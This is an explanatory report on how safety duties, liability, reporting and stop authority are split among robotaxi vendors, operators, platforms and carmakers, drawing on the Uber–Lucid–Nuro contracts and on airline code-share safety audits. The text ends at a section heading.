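# Dividing safety responsibility among autonomy vendor, operator and platform

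## The companies involved and four kinds of responsibility

Several companies often work together to produce a robotaxi (a self-driving taxi) or an AI agent. An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that carries out a task by acting in other software, for instance by looking up a customer's order and refunding it. One company usually develops the software that makes the decisions, and another operates it day to day. A third often brings in the customers or rents out the computers that run the software. Each company can affect the service's safety, and contracts and laws divide the safety work, the cost of accidents and the power to intervene among them.

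The *autonomy vendor* develops the software that drives the vehicle or, for an AI agent, the model that makes its decisions. The *operator* deploys the system and runs it day to day, such as a robotaxi fleet company or a business that uses an agent. The *platform* is the company through which customers reach the service, such as a ride-hailing app, or through which the operator reaches the model, such as a cloud host. Robotaxis usually involve a fourth company, the carmaker.

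### A robotaxi ride

Uber, the American ride-hailing company, offers many other companies' robotaxis in its app. In Las Vegas, its riders can get a car from Motional, the autonomous-driving arm of the carmaker Hyundai. Since 16 November 2026, they can also get one from Zoox, which Amazon owns.

In its *Safety Guidelines for Autonomous Mobility and Delivery Providers on the Uber Platform*, Uber (2025) asks each partner for a Safety Plan. The plan covers where the cars will run, how the partner keeps them safe, which laws and standards it complies with, how it will respond to an incident and which safety figures it will send to Uber every month. Uber's staff discuss the plan with the partner, attend a demonstration on site and make a recommendation before the cars join the network. They do not verify the evidence behind the plan because, Uber says, partners know their own operations best. Uber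 also leaves partners to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough for public roads, stating that "Partners own this responsibility." In a summary of the programme, Uber (2026) describes assessing each plan on its own terms rather than holding every partner to the same standard, so two robotaxi companies in the same city may pass the review on different evidence.

Riders cannot choose a Zoox car directly, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026). They request an UberX or a similar class of ride and may be matched with a robotaxi, and a setting in the app improves the odds. Motional describes the same setting in the announcement of its own Las Vegas service. The platform therefore matches cars to riders and takes the payment. Singh (2026), in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*, writes that Uber aims to control the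 passenger, the booking, the dispatch and the payment while the developers compete over the car.

Once the car sets off, the automated driving system (ADS) takes over. The ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving without a human driver. It chooses the speed, the gap in traffic and when to yield, based on how the vendor's engineers designed and tested it. Nuro, a vendor whose cars are in testing for Uber, states in a document on the Texas Department of Public Safety's website that a safety operator inside the car monitors it when it runs with a driver, and a remote assistant monitors it when it runs without one. A rider who needs help on a Motional trip reaches human support through the Uber app. The first person to hear about a problem inside the car may therefore be on the platform's side, rather than one of the engineers who could explain it.

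After a trip, the operator is responsible for charging, cleaning, inspecting and sometimes repairing the car. Uber's guidelines group this work with remote assistance, field support and incident management in a component on operational safety, separate from the one on vehicle safety. Until recently, one company tended to be both vendor and operator. Fortune (2026) reported that in Uber's earlier deals, the robotaxi companies owned and operated their own cars. By December 2025, Uber was working with both a technology developer and a fleet operator in some deployments, and it made coordination between them one of the main changes in that year's guidelines.

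The carmaker's part is easy to overlook because it mostly ends when the car leaves the factory. But when the ADS commands the car to brake, it relies on brakes that the carmaker designed. Local 10's *Uber plans to offer autonomous taxi rides in San Francisco* (2025) described the robotaxi that Uber is preparing for the area as a vehicle based on a Lucid electric car, with self-driving technology from Nuro and riders supplied through Uber's app. Nuro's Texas document lists Nuro as the vehicle's owner and describes the logos of all three companies on its exterior, so a pedestrian trying to work out who was to blame for a near miss would see three company names.

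### An AI agent's task

An AI agent's work passes between companies many times within a single task. For example, an online furniture shop might use an agent to handle returns. A customer writes that a table arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's software combines that message with the shop's instructions, which allow refunds of up to $200 without human approval, and a list of actions the agent can take. It sends all of this to another company's model through an API, an interface that lets software send requests and receive answers. The shop rents this access from a cloud host.

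The host checks the shop's account, runs the model on its own computers and returns the output. This output is only text requesting the order record in a format the shop's software recognises, so no money has moved yet. The shop's software fetches the record and sends it back through the API. The next output is a request for a $180 refund. The shop's software checks the amount against the limit and instructs the payment company to issue the refund, and the customer receives a confirmation. The host adds two API requests to the shop's bill.

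Here the shop is the operator. It chose the task, wrote the instructions, set the limit and gave the agent access to the payment system. The cloud host is the platform. The model developer is the autonomy vendor. It did most of its work months earlier, when it trained and tested the model, and it may never see the conversation, depending on the cloud terms. If the agent refunds the wrong person, the cause could be the model's handling of the message, a careless instruction from the shop or an outdated order record, but the customer has dealt only with the shop. Many businesses buy access directly from the model developer instead of through a cloud host, which makes the developer both vendor and platform.

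### Comparing the roles

Airlines have long sold journeys that other companies carry out. Under a code-share, the *marketing carrier* sells a seat under its own flight number on an aircraft flown by another airline, the *operating carrier*. Airlines and regulators have had to settle, partly through audits, what the seller must know about its partner's safety, so code-sharing is a natural comparison for newer services.

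| | Robotaxi service | Code-shared flight | AI agent reached through a cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy vendor | Developer of the ADS, such as Nuro | None; the operating carrier's pilots fly the aircraft | Model developer |
| Operator | Fleet company, or the vendor itself | Operating carrier | Business that deploys the agent |
| Platform | Ride-hailing app, such as Uber | Marketing carrier | Cloud host |
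| Maker of the machine | Carmaker, such as Lucid | Aircraft manufacturer | No close equivalent |
| Customer of the platform | Rider | Passenger | Operator |

The empty place in the airline column limits the comparison with robotaxis. Aircraft have autopilots, but the pilots remain in command, and the operating carrier employs and trains them. The company that runs the flight therefore also controls the judgement the flight depends on. A robotaxi fleet company may keep every car clean, charged and in good repair but have no say in how the car turns left across traffic. Airline practice is good evidence of what a seller can demand from an operator, but much weaker evidence of how an operator should check software that it did not write and cannot inspect.

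The two kinds of platform also differ in their contact with customers and their technical role. A ride-hailing company sells to the rider, so it knows who was in the car, can message that person and receives the complaint. A cloud host sells to the operator and may not know that the furniture shop's customer exists. But the host has a larger technical role, because every step of the agent's reasoning runs on its computers, and a fault there can interrupt a task halfway through. The ADS does the driving in the car itself, and Uber's computers have no part in the decision to brake.

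### How roles shift, and how common these arrangements are

The roles describe functions, so a company can fill more than one, and its roles can change from one service to another. According to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026), Zoox designs its own vehicle and aims to be self-sufficient, while Waymo and Uber increasingly rely on partners to build vehicles and service fleets. A customer who books through Zoox therefore deals with one company, but booking the same car through Uber involves two.

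Uber has occupied nearly every position. According to S&P Global Mobility, a research firm for the car industry, Uber set up a unit to develop its own self-driving technology in 2015, sold it to the start-up Aurora in December 2020 after heavy losses and a fatal accident, and then became a platform for other developers' vehicles. In 2026 it began moving into ownership. Fortune reported plans to buy up to 20,000 Lucid vehicles with Nuro's technology and 10,000 from the carmaker Rivian, with an option to increase the Rivian purchase to 50,000. Uber also markets a dashboard that gives operators a real-time view of every vehicle in a fleet, and an insurance programme that covers manufacturers, ADS providers, owners and fleet managers. The programme lists owners and fleet managers separately, so even the operator's role can be split in two. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that another Uber division,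 AV Labs, will develop algorithms for ride-hailing and share them with the vendors. Uber would then be supplying part of the driving know-how, which would make it harder to treat as only a seller of trips.

The number of Uber's partners grew quickly in 2026. Axios' *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis* (2026) counted more than 20 autonomous-vehicle partners in February, Uber's policy paper *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) cited more than 25 in the spring, and Technopolis News reported more than 30 by mid-November. These totals overstate the robotaxi business because they include delivery robots and drones, and some of the partners have not started commercial service. Uber has agreements with more than a dozen robotaxi makers, according to AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026).

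The numbers of cars and cities are more modest. Uber disclosed in November that it was aiming for about 700 robotaxis on its platform by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 in 2027 (Tessier, 2026, *Uber : réservations en hausse, robotaxis en ligne de mire*). In April S&P Global Mobility had given Uber's goal as 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2027, about fifty times as many. Uber's autonomous services were live in seven cities in early August, with eight more planned by the end of the year (ANI, 2026, *Uber Q2*). At least one planned launch has since slipped. According to AiSeek, the Nuro and Lucid service in the San Francisco area will open to the public in the first quarter of 2027. Even so, Uber arranges millions of autonomous trips a year, according to its policy paper, and each involves at least one other company.

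Sharing a robotaxi service between companies may not become the norm everywhere. Szumski (2026) notes in *Uber Earnings* that Waymo, one of the largest robotaxi companies, partners with Uber in Austin and Atlanta but increasingly enters new American cities alone. Szumski expects this to make it more likely that Uber will have to finance vehicles itself. Uber would then take on more of the operator's role. This would change the split between companies again but not end it, because Uber would still need another company's software to drive the cars.

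### Four meanings of "responsible for safety"

In its policy paper, Uber writes that "accountable parties should be clear from day one" but doesn't specify which company should be accountable for what. "Responsible for safety" can mean at least four different things, and establishing who is responsible in one sense does little to establish who is responsible in the others.

A company may have a *duty to perform a safety task*, meaning something specific it must do to reduce risk, such as inspecting brakes, testing new software before release or limiting what an agent can spend. A company can neglect this duty for months without anybody getting hurt. *Liability for harm* means having to pay for injury or damage, and it arises only once harm occurs. It does not necessarily fall on the company that neglected a task. Some laws impose liability regardless of fault, and an injured person may have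 a claim against a company that did everything its contracts required.

The *duty to know and report* requires a company to find out about failures and report them to a regulator or a partner. Uber's demand for monthly figures on collisions, traffic citations and complaints creates such a duty between companies, in addition to any duties the partner has to the authorities. The last kind of responsibility is *stop authority*, which requires both the legal right and the technical means to halt a system or part of it. A platform with a contractual right to suspend a fleet can stop sending it riders, but that right alone does not enable the platform to pull over a moving car.

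The owner-driver of an ordinary taxi has all four kinds of responsibility. The driver checks the tyres, answers for a crash, reports it and stays ready to brake. When several companies provide the ride, each kind can belong to a different company, as a short invented case shows.

In an imaginary state, a city's robotaxi service involves a fleet company, an autonomy vendor, a ride-hailing app and a carmaker. The fleet company's contract requires it to recalibrate a car's cameras each time it washes the car. One night its staff skip the recalibration on several cars, and the next morning one of those cars turns too tightly and injures a cyclist. The state requires the carmaker to pay for injuries that its cars cause while driving themselves, so the cyclist claims against the carmaker. The city gave the operating permit to the ride-hailing app, which must report every crash within a day. Only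 the vendor's control room can order the cars off the road.

The fleet company had the task of calibrating the cameras, the carmaker has liability for the crash, the app company has the duty to report it, and the vendor has the authority to stop the cars. The app company can report the time and place of the crash but doesn't know about the camera problem. The vendor would halt the other uncalibrated cars if it knew about them, but only the fleet company's staff know, and no rule requires them to tell the vendor. The carmaker pays for a mistake made in a depot its staff have never entered, unless a contract lets it recover the money from the fleet company.

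## What contracts assign in a three-company robotaxi service

Robotaxi companies rarely publish their contracts with one another. An exception is the Vehicle Production Agreement that Uber and the carmaker Lucid signed on 16 July 2025, which Lucid attached to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors about a major event. Uber, or fleet operators it picks, will buy at least 20,000 Lucid Gravity cars with built-in self-driving hardware over the six years after production starts. An Uber subsidiary also agreed to buy $300 million of Lucid's shares, and Lucid will spend the money on engineering and building the cars. Uber is therefore Lucid's customer and shareholder as well as the platform.

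Nuro, the autonomy vendor, did not sign the agreement between Uber and Lucid, although its software will drive the cars. Two companies cannot impose duties on a third by contract, so Lucid promised Uber that it would have a separate contract with Nuro, the Integration Agreement, containing certain terms. Lucid can enforce those terms against Nuro, but Uber has to rely on whatever Nuro promised Uber elsewhere. A steering committee appointed by Uber and Lucid, with no seat for Nuro, oversees the work and meets at least once a month.

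The agreement makes Lucid responsible for its subcontractors' failures as if they were its own, but states that Nuro is not a subcontractor. Lucid is therefore not responsible to the buyer for Nuro's software, whereas in an ordinary supply chain the company that sells the finished product is responsible for all its suppliers.

Lucid redacted many passages and left most of the schedules blank, saying that they are not material and that it treats them as confidential. "Material" is a securities-law test of what matters to investors, so a passage that is not material can still determine which company pays after a crash.

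### Updates to the driving software

Nuro can send a car new software over the air, so the car may drive differently a month after it passes inspection at Lucid's factory. Section 3.1(d) requires Lucid to give Nuro access to the interfaces needed for these updates. Lucid will not test, validate, send or install the updates, and it accepts no liability for defects in them or for their effects on the car.

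It makes sense for Nuro to test the software it writes, since Lucid's engineers did not design it and would struggle to judge it. The harder question is who checks Nuro's work before an update reaches thousands of cars. The agreement has a schedule titled "Technology Update Validation and Testing Procedures", but the page under the title is blank, so outsiders cannot tell whether Uber must approve an update, whether Nuro must warn Lucid that one is coming, or how quickly Nuro must withdraw a bad one.

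Under section 9.2, Lucid needs Uber's written consent to alter the car or the specifications for the self-driving hardware. Lucid can act without consent if the law requires the change, the change addresses a hazard, or the car will still meet the specifications, but it must still tell Uber how the car will differ. The published text has no matching rule for Nuro's software, which is likely to change far more often than the hardware. Such a rule may exist in the blank schedule or in a contract between Uber and Nuro.

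The warranty leaves a similar gap. Lucid's standard warranty, included in the filing, covers parts that "a Lucid over-the-air update" damages or disables, but Nuro's updates are not Lucid updates. Lucid redacted two pages of its addendum modifying the warranty for these cars, so the public record does not show who repairs a part that a Nuro update damages or disables.

### The safety case and the permits

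Lucid is responsible for the Gravity as a car. It designs and builds the vehicle, inspects each one before it leaves the factory, and certifies to Uber that it meets the motor vehicle safety standards in force on the day of manufacture. Section 3.2(c) makes Nuro solely responsible for working out which requirements apply to autonomous operation and for demonstrating that the car meets them, though Lucid must cooperate reasonably with Nuro's testing.

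Nuro also has to write the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Section 3.2(d) lists what the parties expect it to cover:

- how Nuro avoids unreasonable risk over the product's whole life
- the vehicle, the software, the operating environment and the people who interact with them
- claims about safety, with arguments and test evidence for each
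- why the test tools and databases behind that evidence deserve trust
- how the companies will keep improving safety while the cars are in service
- whether the car meets the safety and performance requirements that Nuro, Lucid and Uber have agreed among themselves

The last item gives Uber a say in the standard that the safety case must meet. The section cites ISO 26262 and "ISO 24418" as examples of good practice. The second number is probably a slip for ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by the limits of a system's performance rather than by a breakdown. The mistake is harmless, but it reappears in the companies' next agreement nine months later, which suggests that the engineers do their detailed safety work from other documents.

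Lucid must use "commercially reasonable efforts" to provide the information in its possession that Nuro reasonably needs for the safety case. This is weaker than an unconditional promise to provide it, and it doesn't require Lucid to produce new information. If Nuro wanted to know how the brakes perform after three years of taxi work, and Lucid had never tested this, this section of the contract would not oblige Lucid to run the test.

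Section 6.2 divides the permits according to who is driving. Lucid obtains those for making, selling and delivering the car and for its use on public roads by a human driver. "Uber and/or the ADS Provider" obtains those for autonomous operation. The "and/or" is practical because states differ on which company must apply. In California, Nuro secured a permit from the Public Utilities Commission for a pilot service with safety drivers on board, according to S&P Global's *Nuro secures CPUC permit to advance robo-taxi testing in California*. The three companies have since picked Houston as their second market, with a launch planned for mid-2027 (S&P Global's *Uber, Nuro, Lucid plan Houston robo-taxi rollout by 2027*), so they will have to settle who applies under Texas law.

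### Recalls, disputes and termination

Under section 11.4, as between Lucid and Uber, only Lucid can decide whether to recall the cars, and it carries out the repairs at its own expense. This works well for a faulty seat belt, but it also leaves the decision about a fault in the driving software to a company that has agreed not to take part in testing that software.

If the cars sometimes failed to yield to cyclists, Lucid would have to decide on a recall using Nuro's account of the fault, and would then rely on Nuro to write and send the fix. The contract's definition of "Recall" ends in a redacted phrase, which may exclude software faults or assign them differently. In any case, the clause binds only Uber and Lucid, so a safety regulator can order a recall, as the same definition acknowledges.

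Disagreements go first to the steering committee, then to a senior executive at each company, and finally to a single arbitrator in San Francisco. The arbitration is confidential, and the arbitrator can award money but cannot order either company to do something or stop doing it. If Uber believed Lucid was wrongly refusing to recall the cars, the arbitrator could at most make Lucid pay for the consequences.

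Either company can terminate the agreement if the other becomes insolvent or commits a material breach and fails to cure it. Lucid redacted the notice and cure periods. A serious crash is not itself grounds for termination, so to terminate after one, Uber would have to show that Lucid had broken the agreement. Termination would not take any cars off the road, because Uber and its fleet operators would already own them.

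It is unclear whether all the safety duties continue after termination. Section 14.4 lists the articles that stay in force, including those on warranties, regulatory compliance, indemnities and insurance. The list omits Article 3, which contains Lucid's promise to keep the car's interfaces open to Nuro's updates, and Article 11, which covers recalls and the exchange of information about defects. Lucid would keep its legal duties as a manufacturer, and the Integration Agreement or Lucid's separate servicing contract with Uber may cover what the list omits. If they don't, the robotaxis could be left without software updates, which would itself be a safety problem. Lucid also redacted the length of the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it will outlast the cars.

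### Who covers the cost of a claim

Under section 3.2(b), the Integration Agreement must include an *indemnity* from Nuro to Lucid, which is a promise to cover Lucid's losses from claims arising from the "actions or omissions of the ADS". The text after those words is redacted, so the exact scope is uncertain. Nuro must also carry insurance, set up a process for promptly fixing faults that its software causes, and give Lucid the information it needs to comply with regulations.

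Article 12 contains the promises between Uber and Lucid, with separate terms for "Product Liability Claims", in which an outsider seeks damages for death, injury or property damage. Each company will defend and indemnify the other in some of these cases, but the words that specify which cases are almost all redacted. One exception to Lucid's promise concerns violations of the law, including the laws on permits for autonomous vehicles, so Lucid could perhaps refuse to cover Uber if the cars had been running without a permit that Uber or Nuro should have obtained.

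Many claims will be what the agreement calls "Joint Claims", meaning that the allegations or evidence do not tie them to only one company's indemnity. An injured cyclist's lawyer, for example, is likely to sue every company named on the car before anyone has established whether the software, a brake or poor maintenance caused the crash, so the claim would begin as a joint one. Uber and Lucid must then keep each other informed and cooperate on the defence, but Lucid redacted the rules on which company leads the defence and how they split the cost.

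Lucid must carry product liability insurance that expressly covers cars used in ride-hailing networks, along with insurance for cyberattacks and privacy breaches. Uber must ensure that it or its fleet operators hold commercial motor insurance. The filing omits the required amounts. Under Section 17.6, the companies will allocate responsibility for a claim according to the insurance and indemnity articles, the Integration Agreement, and another two-party contract whose parties' names Lucid redacted. Working out who bears the cost of a crash would therefore require at least three contracts, and only part of one is public.

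These omissions matter for safety as well as accounting. An indemnity can make a service safer if the cost of a failure falls on the company best placed to prevent it. Nuro's promise to Lucid shifts cost toward Nuro, which controls the software. But a low cap on what Nuro owes, or a broad exception, would leave much of the cost with companies that cannot fix the code. The published text doesn't show whether either exists.

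### The second agreement

Uber and Lucid signed a further agreement on 14 April 2026. It covers at least 25,000 cars based on a smaller model that Lucid plans to start building in late 2028. The text, in Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2026), closely follows the first agreement but differs on several points about Nuro.

| Subject | July 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates, section 3.1(d) | Nuro sends them; Lucid neither tests them nor answers for them | The same, plus a further duty for Lucid, redacted |
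| Lucid's contract with Nuro, section 3.2(b) | Due by the day of signing; must include insurance and an indemnity for Lucid | Due some time after signing; the section lists no required terms |
| Demonstrating safe autonomous operation, section 3.2 | Nuro alone | No such sentence in the section |
| Safety case, section 3.2 | Nuro writes it with information from Lucid | The same |
| Permits, section 6.2 | Lucid for human driving; Uber and/or Nuro for autonomous operation | Company names redacted |
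| Labels and documents from Lucid, section 6.1 | Those necessary to sell the car | Also those necessary to operate the car with Nuro's software |

Section 3.2(b) no longer commits Lucid to obtaining insurance and indemnity protection from Nuro, but Nuro may still be insuring itself and indemnifying Lucid. The two companies already had a contract for the first car and may have reused its terms for the second.

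Lucid may have taken on more of the regulatory work. Its duty to supply documents now extends to the car with Nuro's software in it. For cars bought outside the United States, Uber's commitment to buy also depends on Lucid being able to obtain and keep the applicable permits. The redactions in section 6.2 prevent a firmer conclusion. Which company had to obtain which kind of permit was public in 2025, but it is not public for the newer car.

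### Uber's review of its partners

Uber also influences safety by deciding which robotaxis can join its app. Its December 2025 guidelines divide the review of a partner into planning, demonstration and operational phases. The first two include the Safety Plan, the site visit and the staff's recommendation. The operational phase lasts as long as the service and adds periodic review meetings to the monthly safety figures.

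The Safety Plan is shorter than a safety case and can summarise one. Uber encourages partners to write a full safety case but does not require it. Uber's staff may compare selected claims with recognised practice. They assess whether the submission is credible "without verifying assumptions and artifacts", so they do not check the premises of the partner's argument or the test results and other records behind it. Instead, Uber asks the partner to certify that it can judge whether its vehicles are safe enough for public roads.

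Uber says it stops there because its partners know their own operations better than it does and it wants to avoid intruding on proprietary information. It also knows of no American regulation that it could apply directly to decide whether a partner's plan is good enough.

The partners' better knowledge is a good reason for Uber not to design their safety programmes, but a poor reason not to check them. Auditors nearly always know less about a business than its managers do, and people want audits because of that gap. Uber could have an outside assessor examine the evidence under a confidentiality agreement to protect trade secrets. The lack of an official standard makes it hard to set a pass mark, but Uber could still confirm that a test took place and produced the result the partner reported.

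A review like this can still reduce some risks, because missing procedures are visible on paper or during a site visit. Uber's staff might notice that nobody is on call at night, that the software developer and the fleet company each expect the other to inspect the cameras, or that there is no plan for retrieving the cars if the whole fleet is grounded. A partner may also find its own gaps when it has to write the plan.

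The review is much less likely to catch a wrong belief about the software. Suppose a partner reports that its cars stopped for school buses in 10,000 simulated encounters. Uber's staff could ask whether the simulation included buses on both sides of the road. If the simulated buses were easier to recognise than real ones, the staff could not tell without examining the simulation.

In Austin, the public can book Waymo's robotaxis only through Uber. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an opinion piece in a transport newsletter, reports that the city's school district, which has no part in the business, documented at least 25 cases in the 2025–26 school year of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Waymo changed its software in December 2025 through a voluntary recall, but the violations continued in January and another followed in March. This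 serious driving fault persisted in a service on Uber's app even though Uber's safety programme had existed since 2022. One case cannot establish how many other faults the review caught, and Uber's guidelines give no figures on partners it turned away or plans it had changed.

Uber emphasises diligence more than crash prevention when it describes the programme's benefits. It says that, for Uber itself, the programme fits its corporate values, ensures "reasonable diligence" on safety, and provides a framework flexible enough for both deliveries and rides. It also says partners will be better placed to "stand together" with Uber after an incident. Uber and the partner involved could then cite the review as evidence that they had taken care.

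The guidelines are also inconsistent about what the review covers. In an early passage, Uber promises the public "meaningful safety diligence", including on whether a particular ADS can operate safely on public roads. Two pages later, it leaves that question to the partner, so a rider who read only the first passage would expect a check that Uber does not make.

The review before launch probably reduces operational risks a little and the risk from bad driving software hardly at all. The monthly figures may be more useful because they let Uber compare partners and notice when one is getting worse, although the partners collect the figures themselves. Uber could strengthen the review with fairly little extra work by asking for the original test records behind the few claims it already examines more closely.

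The Lucid cars will raise a further difficulty because Uber plans to own many of them and may do some of the operational work itself. Under the guidelines, any such work would go through the same review, so Uber's safety staff would be assessing their own company's work.

### How Waymo and Uber divide the work

In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo kept responsibility for the driving and gave Uber most of the other work. Waymo (2024) announced that Uber would dispatch, clean and repair the cars and run the depots. Waymo would still test and operate its ADS, which it calls the Waymo Driver, and provide roadside assistance and some rider support. Liedtka (2025) reported in *Uber and Waymo are rolling out robotaxi services in Atlanta* that the Austin service opened in early 2025 and the Atlanta service on 24 June.

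This split makes it clearer who is responsible for the driving. Waymo wrote, tested and operates the software, so if one of its cars turns badly across traffic, the same company can change it. After the same error in the Lucid service, Nuro would examine the software, Lucid would decide on any recall, and Uber or Nuro would hold the permit.

The announcement does not specify which company inspects a car before it goes back into service. If Uber's depot staff left dirt on a sensor or fitted a brake part badly, Waymo's software would then be driving a car with a fault that Uber caused. The document is a press announcement rather than a contract, and it does not cover indemnities or insurance. The Lucid agreement, even in redacted form, gives more information about both.

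Changing Lanes goes further and writes that Waymo accepts liability for how its driving system operates in every market, including the two it shares with Uber, so that riders will face a single defendant. The newsletter treats this as a sign of confidence and argues that states should refuse permits to companies that will not do the same. Waymo's position may well simplify claims, but an injured person could still sue Uber over a bad repair, because Waymo's acceptance of liability does not limit that person's rights against others.

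### What a contract can and cannot move

A contract can assign tasks, such as testing an update or applying for a permit, and shift costs between the companies through prices, indemnities and insurance. It cannot remove a duty that a company owes to someone who never agreed to the contract.

For example, the Lucid agreement provides that Lucid "shall have no liability" for defects in software updates, which limits what Uber can claim from Lucid. A pedestrian hit by one of the cars is not a party to the agreement, so if state law held Lucid liable for selling a defective car, Lucid could not use the clause as a defence. The pedestrian normally could not use the agreement against Lucid either, for instance by suing over a factory inspection that Lucid had promised Uber and then skipped. Section 21.5 states that the agreement is not intended to benefit outsiders unless it specifically provides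 otherwise. The pedestrian's claim rests on the general law of injury and defective products.

In a hypothetical case, a faulty update from Nuro causes a crash, and a court orders Lucid to pay a pedestrian $5 million. Lucid pays, then claims the indemnity from Nuro. If the indemnity is capped at $3 million, Lucid bears the other $2 million. If Nuro has gone bankrupt and has no insurance that covers the crash, Lucid may bear the whole amount. The pedestrian receives $5 million in every case, provided Lucid can pay. An indemnity is worth only what the company giving it or its insurer can pay, which is a good reason for section 3.2(b) to require Nuro to carry insurance as well.

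Shifting the cost between companies doesn't guarantee that an injured person will receive any money. If Lucid could not pay the pedestrian, Nuro's promise to indemnify Lucid might do the pedestrian little good, because Nuro made that promise to Lucid. The pedestrian would have to find another company that is liable under the law, or an insurer that must pay.

A verdict against Tesla shows that a company can owe a large sum to people with whom it has no contract, even when somebody else was responsible for the driving. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, went through a stop sign in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both outside the car. According to Changing Lanes, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $42.5 million, and the jury added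 $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The case is not a direct precedent for a robotaxi, because Autopilot required a human driver to stay in charge.

Passengers, unlike pedestrians, usually accept a company's terms before they travel, and those terms can be severe. Changing Lanes reports that the terms for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, an automated driving feature for private cars, limit the company's liability to the subscriber even for negligence and defective products, require arbitration and rule out class actions. How much of this a court will enforce depends on the state and the claim, but a passenger and a pedestrian hurt in the same crash could have different routes to compensation.

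Duties to the government are equally hard to transfer. Lucid can ask Uber for help with a regulator's questions, but it remains the manufacturer under federal safety law and must recall a defective car regardless of its contracts. Under the agreement's own terms, its caps on what Uber and Lucid can owe each other do not apply where the law forbids such caps.

A company that delegates a task may also remain responsible for making sure it gets done. Under Uber's guidelines, a partner that delegates operational work to another firm keeps ultimate responsibility for overseeing it. For example, a fleet company that pays a contractor to recalibrate the cars' cameras still has to make sure the contractor does so.

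## Answering for a partner's safety in airline code-sharing

A company that sells its partner's service has to decide how far to check the partner's safety. American airlines faced that decision in the late 1990s, when they sold seats on dozens of foreign airlines whose safety practices no American regulator assessed. Since 2000 the US government has required American airlines to audit the foreign airlines whose seats they sell. Government auditors have also studied how well this requirement works, so code-sharing offers evidence that the robotaxi business does not yet have.

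### How a code-shared flight is sold and flown

In 1998 a traveller could fly to Switzerland under a Delta Air Lines flight number on a Swissair aircraft with a Swissair crew. Delta, the marketing carrier, sold the ticket, but Swissair, the operating carrier, chose the pilots, maintained the aircraft and decided whether it was fit to fly.

Swissair needed an air operator certificate for this, the licence a national aviation authority grants after checking an airline's crews, aircraft, maintenance and management. The holder has *operational control*, the power to start, conduct and end a flight. American airlines exercise it through captains and through dispatchers, who can cancel a flight. A code-share agreement transfers neither the certificate nor operational control, because decisions about fuel, weather, tired crews and postponed repairs affect one another, and a captain could not work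 safely under orders from two head offices. The aviation authority also needs one company whose certificate it can suspend if the flying is unsafe.

The marketing carrier's duties depend on its partner's home country. If both airlines are American, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the safety agency within the Department of Transportation (DOT), certifies and inspects each. The law does not require either airline to audit the other.

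The FAA cannot treat foreign airlines the same way, because international agreements oblige it to accept the home country's certificates and it has no authority to inspect foreign aircraft that never enter the United States. Instead, the American airline must audit its foreign partner and submit the results to the FAA before the first code-shared flight, according to *Code Sharing*, the Department of Transportation's guidance page for airlines.

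| | American partner | Foreign partner |
|---|---|---|
| Who certifies the operating carrier | FAA | The home country's aviation authority |
| What the FAA checks | The airline itself | The home country's authority, and the American airline's audit |
| Audit by the marketing carrier | Voluntary | Required before the first flight, then every 24 months |
| Government approval of the agreement | DOT reviews a minority of agreements, for their effect on competition | DOT must approve, on safety and economic grounds |

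### Korean Air and the 1999 audit

Before 2000, it was up to American airlines to check the safety of their foreign partners. On 2 September 1998, Swissair Flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. Fifty-three of the passengers had bought their tickets from an American carrier, according to *Aviation Safety Under International Code Share Agreements*, a 1999 audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

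In April 1999 Delta suspended its code-share with Korean Air, citing "operational incidents" and the recent loss of a Korean Air cargo aircraft in China. Korean Air had had 11 accidents in nine years, in which 228 passengers died. Delta had had six, with two deaths, while flying about four times as many passenger miles, so Korean Air's accident rate per passenger mile was about seven times Delta's. Air France also suspended its code-share with Korean Air.

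When Delta suspended the code-share, it took its flight numbers off Korean Air's aircraft, but Korean Air kept its certificate and continued flying. In 2000 Korean Air hired a former Delta executive, David Greenberg, to overhaul its flight operations. It then went two decades without a fatal accident, and Delta resumed the partnership. The suspension probably helped, since it hurt Korean Air's revenue and reputation, but the airline faced other pressures too. The South Korean government was demanding change, another Korean Air cargo aircraft crashed near London in December 1999, and the FAA lowered South Korea's safety rating for several months in 2001.

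Delta acted on its own judgement, as did the American partner of a carrier that the DOT Office of Inspector General calls China Air. The carrier had had nine accidents and 471 deaths in nine years. Its partner cancelled their code-share agreement in May 1999, but the department left its authorisation in place. Thai Airways, with five accidents and 215 deaths, was still an active partner of an American airline. The FAA objected that accidents alone do not show that an airline is unsafe. The auditors agreed, but thought the agency should at least examine the accidents.

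The auditors worked between February and July 1999 and examined procedures at the department and the FAA, not the safety of any airline. They found that code-share agreements between American and foreign airlines had grown from 53 in 1994 to 196 in May 1999. Agreements with Asian airlines had grown from 10 to 50, and Asia's accident rate was about four times that of the United States. Yet the department did not ask either airline for information about the foreign partner's safety. If the partner already had permission to fly to the United States, the officials approving the code-share did not consult the FAA. Thai Airways had obtained its permission in 1980, and officials approved its code-share in 1996 without asking for newer safety advice.

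The FAA gave three reasons for its small role: it had no legal authority to judge individual foreign airlines, it already assessed their home countries' regulators, and it lacked staff. The auditors found the second reason weak, because a competent regulator can still oversee a badly run airline. They were more sympathetic to the third, and proposed that the American airlines do most of the work while the FAA checked their methods.

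A recent case had shown that an American airline could assess a foreign partner's safety. In March 1999 the Department of Transportation held up a code-share with Braathens, a Norwegian airline, because the FAA had no first-hand information about the airline. The American partner then submitted its own safety assessment, which the FAA noted closely followed its checklist for American carriers. The Department of Defense, which paid for its staff to fly on code-shared flights, had also begun working with six American airlines on a programme of partner assessments.

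The auditors wanted the FAA to re-examine a sample of the airlines' assessments in depth. They pointed out that without outside checking, each assessment would be only "a carrier's review of its business partner".

### How the foreign audit programme works

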